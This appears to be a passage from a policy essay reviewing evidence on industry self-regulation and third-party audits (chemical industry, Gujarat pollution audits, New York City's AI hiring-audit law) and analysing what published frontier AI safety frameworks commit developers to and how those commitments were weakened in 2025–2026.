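In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One code, for example, required them to keep reducing waste but let each company decide by how much.

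Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly.

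The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. Someone who looked only at members might have credited the programme with their falling pollution. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped members avoid public pressure and left non-members to face more of it.

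Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study did not measure accidents or workers' safety, which the codes also covered and which may have improved.

Responsible Care was also not a law. Firms could choose whether to join the association, and dirtier firms were more likely to be members, perhaps because membership offered some protection from criticism. A law that covers every firm above a certain size avoids this self-selection, but firms can still adopt a code on paper and then do little, which was the other danger King and Lenox identified.

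They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute has twice given the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason it did better.

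The chemical association later required Responsible Care members to have an outside party verify their management systems, according to Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. The poor results from the 1990s therefore apply to the original version, which did not require outside verification.

### Which firms keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to find and report their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had not been explicitly threatened with punishment when they made it, perhaps because plants that promise under threat do so mainly to end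 the threat.

Plants that had often broken the rules were significantly less likely to follow through on their promises. A regulator that relies on promises will therefore tend to see the least improvement in the firms that most need it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's existing wish to comply but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. Because regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch, some of the apparent effect of their attention may come from other differences between the plants.

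Customers can sometimes monitor firms in place of inspectors. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified to international management standards. These firms chose how closely to follow the standards based partly on how much their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers. The firms' own capabilities also mattered.

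### More inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether more inspections make firms behave better. Working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, they randomly selected a group of industrial plants, doubled how often inspectors visited them, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

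The regulator became more than twice as likely to cite these plants for breaking pollution standards. Yet the plants complied only slightly more than the others, and Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the standard. Judging the extra inspections by the number of visits and citations would have greatly overstated their success.

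The likely reason is that the regulator was already sending its inspectors to the plants it suspected most. According to Duflo and colleagues, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra random visits went more often to plants with lesser violations, which rarely faced serious consequences. In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

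In their model of the regulator's decisions, inspections that the regulator chose would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the experiment measured the weak effect of the extra visits directly. The regulator still had poor information about pollution, a problem a separate experiment in Gujarat addressed by changing how plants' outside auditors were chosen and paid.

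Gujarat's inspectors were already visiting the worst suspects often, so they had less left to find on additional visits. A regulator that does no inspections might gain much more from its first few. But it would also know less about which firms to visit, so it might choose badly at first.

### Which conditions recur

Several studies suggest that firms follow their plans more closely when an outsider can notice a failure and penalize it. Short and Toffel found this with regulators, and Christmann and Taylor found it with customers. King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions, is consistent with this, but it did not compare the programme with an otherwise similar one that had them.

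Several studies also suggest that the outsider must be able to judge what the firm is doing. Meat inspectors worked inside the plants but could not assess the plans, and Gujarat's inspectors often lacked good information about pollution. The second study of state programmes found that even what a plant's reported emissions meant depended on whether regulators could verify them.

Evidence from Massachusetts and from the state programmes that made prevention cheaper supports the view that cost matters. Bennear's results fit this explanation too, but they do not show how many of the plants saved money.

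The evidence for each of the other conditions comes from a single study. Only Short and Toffel found that a poor record predicted broken promises, or that promises made without a threat worked better. The evidence that it helps to let regulators choose whom to inspect comes only from the Gujarat study.

The best evidence that a required plan can work with little checking therefore comes from pollution control, where a firm can often save money by wasting less. None of these studies tested a plan that required a company to delay a profitable product, as an AI safety framework might.

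## Do outside audits work, and does it matter who pays the auditor?

Outside audits can change what firms do, but an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to report what the firm wants. In an experiment in Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. A package of reforms that ended this arrangement cut false reports by about 80%, and the dirtiest plants then polluted less. But an independent auditor is not enough. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, but the law sets no pass mark, few employers have posted an audit, and the city has done little to enforce it.

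### The auditor's conflict of interest

Suppose a factory can choose between two auditors, one known for strict reports and the other for lenient ones. A factory that pollutes too much will prefer the lenient auditor, and will hire it again if the report is favourable. The lenient auditor may also charge less, since it can skip the measurements if it has already decided what to report. Strict auditors can therefore lose business even if nobody pays a bribe.

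*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites studies finding that auditors are also more lenient when they face more competition or hope to sell the client other services. Competition usually improves a service for the paying customer, which here is the firm being audited rather than the people who need an accurate report.

The value of a good reputation can partly offset this. If regulators or investors trust some auditors more than others, a clean firm may pay extra for one they trust. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when a few large firms dominate the market. But they saw recent American history as suggesting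 that this incentive does not keep reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

Governments have mostly let companies keep hiring their own auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of American public companies under an oversight board, but Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of doing so. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly.

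### How audits worked in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the state's audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

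Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them only briefly. Industry groups asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

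### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010, alongside their experiment with extra inspections. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, which differed from the old one in four ways.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
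| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, auditors received 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks |

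The repeat checks measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the usual system, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were.

Auditors in the usual system were not very honest. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. The auditors seem to have picked figures that were legal but not suspiciously good. Sometimes they even reported more pollution than there was, presumably because making up a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

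Across all pollutants, the new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal from 29% to about 5%. Some auditors still cheated, since suspiciously many particle readings remained just below the limit. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

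### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, excluding those also receiving extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

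The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the average effect depends heavily on a few extreme readings. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the highest readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

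The way the regulator punished plants probably explains the pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was over ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore risky mainly for extreme polluters. That risk was real, because the regulator had disconnected about a tenth of the plants in the study in the year before it began. If the regulator had never punished anyone, better audits might have changed little.

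Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. These estimates rely on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of what plants spent to reduce it.

### Which of the four changes did the work?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which is too few plants per group for reliable results. The changes also depend on one another. If a central pool pays a fixed fee but the plant still chooses the auditor, a lenient auditor will still get more work. If someone else assigns the auditor but nobody repeats the measurements, the plant can pay the auditor privately for a false report.

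The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and the evidence for its effect is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped when the bonus started, while reports in the usual system stayed roughly level. The bonus probably made auditors more truthful, but something else could have changed for those plants at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants in the usual system if the colleges had recently checked their work elsewhere, which suggests the risk of a repeat check mattered too.

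The experiment therefore does not prove that it matters who pays. The new fee was nearly double the usual price, so auditors could afford to do the work. It also came from money raised for the study, so the plants paid nothing. An auditor might be just as honest if the plant paid a compulsory fee but could not choose the auditor or withhold the money.

Gujarat has since adopted a similar system. Since 2015, the state has used software to assign auditors at random, while the plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the experiment, adds that academic auditors recheck the work, but does not mention a bonus for accuracy. Neither account gives results for the statewide system, so we do not know whether auditors kept reporting honestly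 once the researchers were no longer in charge. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What affects how many violations an auditor records

Factory audits provide evidence from a much larger market. Clothing brands and other multinational companies require their suppliers to meet a code of conduct on working conditions, and hire private auditors to check. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified only weeks earlier. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them.

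Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

These were ordinary commercial audits, and nobody repeated them to check how many violations each factory really had. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may actually have fewer violations, for example because they are better run or had time to prepare. But the finding about payment fits what happened in Gujarat, and the other findings suggest that money is not the only source of leniency. Short and colleagues argue that returning auditors tend to look for the same problems as last time and may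 become friendly with the managers.

However, changing auditors often has a drawback, because the new auditor must spend time learning how the client works. Where this takes long, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year. This seems likely to apply to AI developers. An auditor might not know which records to ask for on a first visit, but after several visits might become reluctant to request them.

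### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool for racial and sex bias, and must post a summary on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

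The main statistic in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the law allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as the employer publishes the result.

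In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had complied a few months after the law took effect. They had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

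An outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, only some of which are breaches. The employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit and be withholding it. It might have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where the students could not find them.

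The law's definition makes this worse. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software differently, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city, so the law changed its conduct without producing an audit.

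### Why the published audits reveal so little

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors' accounts suggest that some companies withheld poor results. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. Some auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

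Withholding a bad audit result can be rational for an employer. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. The employer faces the city's penalty only if someone discovers that it withheld an audit.

The audits that employers did publish had other problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so not every employer hid bad results. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the extreme assumption that all these applicants belonged to whichever group would lower the ratio most, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. A milder assumption put the figure at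 28%.

The law also lets auditors use artificial test data when an employer has too few real applicants. In at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so they would not show how the tool treats real people. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so a company might post an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which it gave a "fail".

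Most of these practices were legal. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially hard because the employer hires the auditor, but the tool's vendor often holds the data. Groves and colleagues also found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Under such rules, even a fully independent auditor could follow the law and produce a report of little use.

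### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law during the law's first two years. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary for employers, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

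The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mainly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. In one case, the caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

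The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department did not properly use its official workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. The review covered only companies that researchers or campaigners already knew had published an audit, so it could not catch an employer that had ignored the law completely.

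The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. But Timko and Schmidt note that it refused to investigate why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its claim about widespread violations is weak because it has chosen not to look for them. Employers pay for the audits under Local Law 144, but the city still needed money and expertise to check that the audits were done and were adequate.

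### Four ways an audit requirement can fail

**No audit takes place.** About 30% of the plants in Gujarat submitted no report in a typical year, despite the threat of closure, and the new system did not change this. Some claimed that the rules did not cover them. The best remedy is a clear definition of who needs an audit, ideally with a public list of the organisations covered. Laws that apply above a certain revenue and amount of computing power should be harder to avoid this way than Local Law 144, since a large AI developer would struggle to claim that it falls below those thresholds.

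**The standard sets no minimum requirement.** New York's auditors could calculate every ratio correctly without anyone having to decide whether the tool was acceptable. Even an independent auditor would be in a similar position with a vague AI safety framework. Someone has to set a requirement that the organisation could fail to meet.

**The firm captures the auditor.** A captured auditor serves the firm's interests rather than those of the people relying on the report. Gujarat's four changes are the best-tested remedy, but repeat checks were unusually easy there because a college could remeasure the same chimney within days. Much of an AI audit would depend on judgement, such as whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough. Honest auditors might disagree about that, so disagreement would be weaker evidence of cheating. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer may therefore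 matter more for AI than it did for pollution, but Illinois's law leaves that choice with the developer.

**Audits can fail because nobody acts on the findings.** Gujarat's regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants only slightly over the pollution limit, and those plants did not clean up even when their auditors became more honest. New York City declined to fully investigate even the potential violations the Comptroller had reported to it. Preventing this requires a public body that has enough staff to read the reports and is willing to impose penalties.

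An audit requirement works only if it avoids all four failures, so modest weaknesses compound. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of breaches lead to action. Making every auditor perfectly honest would raise that to 51%.

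## What do the published AI safety frameworks commit developers to?

An auditor checking whether a developer followed its framework can hold the developer only to what the framework promises. The firm promises in the published frameworks mostly concern procedure, such as how often the company must publish a report or who must approve it. Promises about what the company will do with a dangerous model are usually looser, and the leading developers weakened several of them in 2025 and 2026.

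### Two documents at one company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote for SB 53 and other regulations. In December 2025 it became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It also publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and remains voluntary.

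Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says the company's voluntary policy would describe what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July adds that the company wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation.

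Keeping the documents separate also limits Anthropic's legal risk, although the company does not give this as a reason. Under SB 53, breaking a promise in the compliance document could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. If the same promise were only in the voluntary policy, breaking it would mainly damage the company's reputation, unless the company also made a false statement that the law bans.

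The two documents also cover different dangers. In December 2025 Anthropic said the compliance framework covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and sabotage or loss of control by AI. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* now adds harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that the European code treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. METR, which tests AI models, wrote the draft as a template for developers and marked which passages came from the code, from SB 53 or from neither.

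According to the grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic's compliance framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, roughly as SB 53 does. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" only for much worse events, such as threats to human existence, and has no threshold for cyberattacks. If a model helped criminals shut down hospitals in a cyberattack and 60 patients died, only the compliance framework would clearly apply.

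Anthropic's compliance framework sets two tiers for each danger. For cyberattacks, the lower tier covers models that give meaningful assistance, and the higher tier covers models that can run complete operations by themselves. For each tier, Anthropic must argue that the model is safe enough. The tiers have no numerical cut-offs, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that Anthropic had put a model in the wrong one. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on a judgement about the scale and probability of harm. The framework mainly covers models that Anthropic has released, though "some internal uses" may fall under it.

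### Which promises could an outsider find broken?

The voluntary policy sets four capability thresholds. A model crosses the lowest one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The other three cover novel chemical or biological weapons, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and AI that automates research.

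The research threshold is the only one with a number for the pace of progress. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If models normally become nine times as powerful in a year, by a measure combining computing power and better algorithms, doubling the rate means they make two years' progress in one year and become 9 × 9 = 81 times as powerful. But Anthropic has to estimate the normal rate itself, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". An outsider could not check the result without the company's internal data.

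For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone. At the research threshold, for example, the policy recommends that developers make a strong case that even a malicious employee with full access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans there include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and doing ambitious security research.

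Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the company's directors. The decision needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it rests largely on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

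The table sorts some of the policy's commitments by who could find a breach.

| Commitment | Who could find a breach |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Anyone |
| Publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes | Anyone |
| Disclose every redaction in a public risk report | An employee or reviewer who has the full report |
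| Show the full report to at least 200 employees | An employee or auditor |
| Commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year | An employee or auditor, unless Anthropic publishes the review |
| Keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as now | A skilled tester, though experts could disagree about what counts as equally strong |
| Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained | Almost nobody outside, since Anthropic judges both its lead and the case |
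| "Strongly consider" pausing in other situations | Nobody |

Outsiders can most easily check the promises to publish documents. Even when Anthropic describes its safeguards in a risk report, the description binds it only loosely, because it can depart from the description as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. The yearly outside review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so it might reveal a gap between policy and practice but would probably miss a gap between means and ends.

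Frameworks can make more specific promises. METR's template includes a threshold that a model crosses if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A tester with access to the model could show that it had crossed this threshold. A precise threshold can still be wrong, and METR does not claim that its template would reduce risk to an acceptable level.

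### Scores for twelve frameworks

Most other frameworks are vaguer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria covered how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces risks and governs the process.

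On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. A partial treatment with few details scored 25%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will". One or two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

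The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each subject from its competitors would have scored 54%. Developers could therefore promise much more without devising new commitments, particularly on governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% but the median company scored 20%.

Stelling and colleagues judged risk analysis to be the weakest area, since even the combined best practices scored only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. None committed to a process for discovering unforeseen kinds of danger. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and more than half had no executive in charge of risk.

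Whether young companies should be held to the standards of nuclear power is debatable, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational. Most of them worked at SaferAI, which had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write the framework that came third. The scores measure what a company promises in writing, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one because it writes less. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts, found that evidence on how well such measures work in practice remains limited.

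### Comparing the largest developers

The most recent comparison is the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to early June. The table compares their grades for safety frameworks with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with the overall scores from Stelling and colleagues.

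| Developer | Overall score, 2025 | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had published no framework and received a D- or an F.

The five published frameworks differ on which harms they are meant to prevent. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's starts at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and Google DeepMind's refers to "severe" harm without defining it. A chemical attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

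The frameworks also differ in how they turn test results into decisions. OpenAI's requires specified kinds of safeguards for a model that reaches "High" capability, and can require the company to halt development if a model reaches "Critical". An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders can overrule it. Google DeepMind's adds an early warning level below its main thresholds and matches each threshold to a recommended level of security against theft. The index's reviewers could not tell who at the company could stop a release that executives wanted.

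Meta uses scores on hacking challenges to help classify cyber risk, but discloses no equivalent cut-offs for chemical and biological weapons. xAI sets numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but does not specify what happens if a model exceeds them, which is why one reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### How the promises changed in 2025 and 2026

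Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained the best-known commitment in any framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. A March 2025 revision dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before the company reached the level below. A May 2025 revision narrowed the security standard, which no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not mainly depend on theft.

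On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the unilateral commitment to pause. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Neither condition is met if a less careful competitor is close behind. An April revision clarified that the company might still choose to pause.

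Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The critics have a good point about timing, since a promise to stop matters most when competitors would not stop. Anthropic may still be right that stopping alone would do more harm than good. That depends on whether other developers or governments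 would respond to its example, which nobody knows.

Other developers moved in the same direction. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the change does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's final framework of August 2025 dropped specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. The index's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

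Some revisions strengthened the frameworks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and risky uses of models inside the company. Anthropic's grade rose after it dropped the pause commitment, probably because the graders found its framework the most detailed, but a detailed framework can still leave a company free to do what it wants when the decision matters most.

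SB 53 did not prevent the February change. Two months earlier, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their safety practices as competition intensified. Anthropic did announce the change openly, but the pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, which it had deliberately kept separate from its legal duties.

### When a developer writes its own rule

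Suppose two developers are about to launch similar models, and neither has time to finish testing for biological weapons risk. One developer's framework requires the test before every release, so it must delay the launch or break the law. The other has promised to test only "as appropriate", so it can launch on time and truthfully report full compliance. The law therefore puts the developer with the stricter commitment at a disadvantage, even though both models are equally untested.

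The stricter developer can also avoid its requirement by amending its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so it could apparently remove the requirement, launch the model the same day and publish the change and justification a month later. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter than the law here, because the board must approve a change and the company must publish it by the day it takes effect, although the company can amend that rule too.

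High compliance will therefore be hard to interpret. Developers may have promised only what they were going to do anyway, as with the treaties that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom discussed.

The companies have also influenced the laws. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were modest and resembled what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed. Edelman found a similar pattern with employers, whose own procedures became the courts' idea of compliance. Drawing on existing practice helped lawmakers see that the measures were feasible, but it also means that developers helped set the legal minimum as well as writing the documents that go beyond it.

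In its proposal for federal law, Anthropic (2026) calls transparency alone "not sufficient for advanced AI". Its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic judges its own arguments.

The European code comes closer to setting an outside standard. Its signatories must define "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, explain why these ensure safety and leave a margin for error. They also commit to a framework that is "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. The AI Office could therefore object to a vague framework even if the developer had followed it fully. California's Attorney General would have to show that the framework failed to describe something the law requires.

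## Do AI developers do what their frameworks say?

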